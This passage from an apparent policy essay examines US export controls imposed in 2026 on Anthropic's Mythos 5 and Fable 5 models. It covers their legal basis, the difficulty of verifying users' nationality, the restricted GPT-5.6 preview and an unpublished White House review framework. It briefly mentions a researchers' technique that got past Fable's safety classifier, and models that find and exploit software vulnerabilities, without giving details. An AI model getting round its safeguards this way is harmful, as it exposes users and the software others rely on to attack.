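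Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, dropping the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable stayed offline.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that it did so after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic listed four:

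- It will give government evaluators early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will promptly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a common, voluntary security standard.

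The letter restricted who could use the models, but the settlement concerned how well Anthropic tests and protects them. Neither these commitments nor the new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique helps Anthropic tell Americans from foreigners. The government seems to have used nationality because it offered a quick way to stop the models. Export law gave it power over foreigners' access, but it had no equivalent power over a flaw in a classifier.

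In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which supports its view that the flaw was minor. Anthropic also says that government researchers praised Fable's safeguards, including those in the original version. These researchers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is itself part of the Commerce Department. Their praise is hard to reconcile with an emergency. But this evidence comes through Anthropic, and the government has not published its own.

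Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, as lawmakers had suggested. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the same center (S&P Global, 2026).

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June before the letter was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which draws on the letter's published text, expresses more doubt about it.

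One problem is that the provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied equally to civilians in other countries, such as Norway. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice procedure attached to that power. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency process as licence applications.

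The department had to treat a conversation with Claude as an export or a release of the model, even though the user never sees the weights or the source code. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that under the department's theory, a transfer can occur even when the user and the model are both in the United States.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers a possible defence based on distillation. The government might argue that giving a foreign laboratory access to Claude amounts to giving away the technology, because the laboratory can train a copy from enough of Claude's answers. The essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. The government's point is somewhat stronger than this comparison implies, because distillation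 from Claude has already happened on a large scale. That justifies stopping accounts that collect answers in bulk, but it doesn't explain why one Canadian lawyer's question about a contract should need a licence.

The department could instead have argued that particular answers contain controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks that argument might work for answers that help build equipment or software for cyberattacks. But the letter named whole models rather than categories of answers. The House had also voted in January to extend export control to remote access, a change that would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

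The legal basis for controlling access therefore looks weak, although a court might defer to the government on national security. Legion's lawsuit put the question before a judge, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which left little reason to answer it.

### A nationality check without nationalities

Anthropic turned the models off for Americans because it couldn't tell which users were American. It said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it had asked only some users for identity documents.

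Location is a poor substitute for checking nationality and residence status. Suppose a provider admits only users whose payment card and network connection are both American. If there are 10 million such users and 3 percent are foreign nationals without permanent residence, the provider would give 300,000 people access without a licence. It would also shut out Americans connecting from abroad.

Besides a passport, the provider needs proof of immigration status, because a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a foreign person under the EAR. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so a Brazilian with a green card may use the model but a Brazilian on a student visa may not. The provider also has to notice when someone's status changes.

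Exporters can comply with the deemed-export rule because it usually concerns their own employees. A manufacturer with 40 engineers already checks each one's right to work in the United States and can keep the few who need a licence away from certain drawings. A provider of a hosted model would have to do the same for strangers, including its customers' users. When a hospital connects Claude to its own software, Anthropic may know the hospital but not the nurses who use it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

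Licensing each user would have been impractical too. If a million foreign users had each needed a licence, BIS would have taken nearly 33 years to process the applications at its usual pace, even if it did nothing else.

The exemption of 26 June worked because Lutnick approved organisations together with their foreign employees, which replaced a nationality check with a list of customers that Anthropic could apply immediately. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic collected this data from everyone, it could obey another such letter without cutting off Americans. But it would hold sensitive data on a vast number of people for an order that may never come. A law that set out who may use a model and why would be a better reason to collect it.

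### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick relented on Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and that the company had told officials who the partners were. No letter making the request has been published. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news".

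The Next Web (2026) reported roughly 20 partners and described them as government-approved. 高 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, wrote in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that officials had to approve each partner's access individually. OpenAI confirmed that officials knew the partners' names, but not that they could reject any of them. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

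A provider can easily enforce a list of 20 names on a hosted model by leaving everyone else's access switched off. Such a list also avoids the nationality problem. But a firm left off the list had no published standard to meet and no obvious office to ask. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan served under a Democrat, but Republicans in Congress also criticized the June interventions.

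### A voluntary framework that the public can't read

The administration was already preparing a procedure. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

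The order states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. It also makes the threshold for a covered model classified, so a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until an official tells it. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the legal scholar J. Benton Heath argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

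The White House finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. An official told reporters that the administration didn't have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August.

The public knows about the framework only through people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", and that it defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, the developer would restrict its employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Several officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

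The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it remained unclear which models it covers. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate pledge at the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the pledge as a sign that the country will keep relying on self-regulation.

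Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but Kessler's testimony supports its argument. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's dissemination. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days will probably come forward voluntarily.

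### What an ordinary licence offers

Ordinary export licensing is slow and partly secret, yet it gives an applicant more to work with than any of these arrangements.

| | Ordinary export licence | Letter to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published control list and review policies | None published | None published | Classified threshold, unpublished text |
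| Deadline | 90 days to decide or refer to the President, with some pauses | "Until further notice" | None published; took 12 days | Up to 30 days of early access |
| Who decides | BIS, with Defense, Energy and State | The Commerce Department | Officials the government has not named | Several officials, no single office |
| Chance to object | Notice before a denial, then an appeal within Commerce | Negotiation or a lawsuit | None published | None known |

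When BIS intends to refuse an application, it normally tells the applicant why, as far as secrecy allows, and gives them 20 days to reply. Appeals go to a senior official in the same department, and Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. The ordinary procedure therefore offers little independent review, but it does make officials follow a rule they wrote before they knew who the applicants would be.

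The best argument for letters and informal requests is speed. An ordinary licence takes about two months, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a newer version in about three. A government that learned of a dangerous flaw couldn't wait for public comments, and publishing the details might help attackers. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model.

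That argument justifies acting before giving reasons, but not withholding them indefinitely. A statute could let officials suspend a model immediately, then require them to state their case to the developer within days and to a judge within weeks, in closed session if necessary. The suspension would lapse if they missed a deadline. Anthropic, the company that had the most to lose from such a power in June, also says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if the process is statutory, transparent and based on technical facts.

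Published criteria would also have a drawback, because a developer could tune a model to fall just below a known threshold, as a diverter can order exactly eight servers. Officials could keep the test questions secret but publish what they test for, how serious a result has to be and who decides. That would leave developers little to exploit and still let outsiders check whether two companies with similar models were treated similarly.

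### Can the customer get it elsewhere?

Refusing a sale achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing from another country. Export law has long taken this into account, and American rules call it foreign availability. The test is whether a comparable item is actually available from a non-American source in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. An exporter can submit evidence, and a favourable finding can lead BIS to relax the control unless national security requires otherwise. The procedure is meant for items on the control list, so Anthropic probably couldn't have used it against the June letter, but foreign availability is worth considering for any restriction.

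If a German firm offers a five-axis mill as precise as the one from Ohio, officials can compare the two machines on one measurement, then ask how many the German firm can make. Quantity hardly matters for a downloadable model, because anyone who has the weights can copy them, so the limit becomes the chips needed to run it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Joe Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

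Comparing quality is much harder, because one model can match another at one task and fall far behind at a different one. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found them all, but as American products they wouldn't count as foreign sources. Kimi K2.7 would count, because it comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its models. It found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

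So for the behaviour that prompted the letter, a foreign attacker apparently had a substitute in Kimi, which Washington could not switch off by sending a letter. But even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could produce the demonstration, so the test was too easy to show how far Kimi was behind Fable on difficult tasks. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. If so, Mythos with its safeguards removed had no foreign equivalent in June, and the case for controlling access to it was much stronger than for Fable.

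By late 2026 the strongest downloadable models were Chinese, and they trailed the best hosted ones by only months. If foreign developers need six months to match a new hosted model and publish the result, barring foreigners from it on launch day denies them its abilities for at most six months, or less if they can reach it through a relay. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software the model could attack. After that, the ban mainly hurts honest foreign customers, unless the government applies it to the next model instead.

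The traditional test also doesn't count the loss of oversight when a refused customer goes elsewhere. When a refused buyer turns to the German mill, the American government loses little information, because neither manufacturer can watch its machine at work. But when a refused user switches from Claude to a downloaded model, the provider can no longer log that user's activity, screen it with classifiers or close the account. The framework under the executive order exempts open models, which nobody can recall, so the government's review covers the models that a provider can monitor and withdraw.
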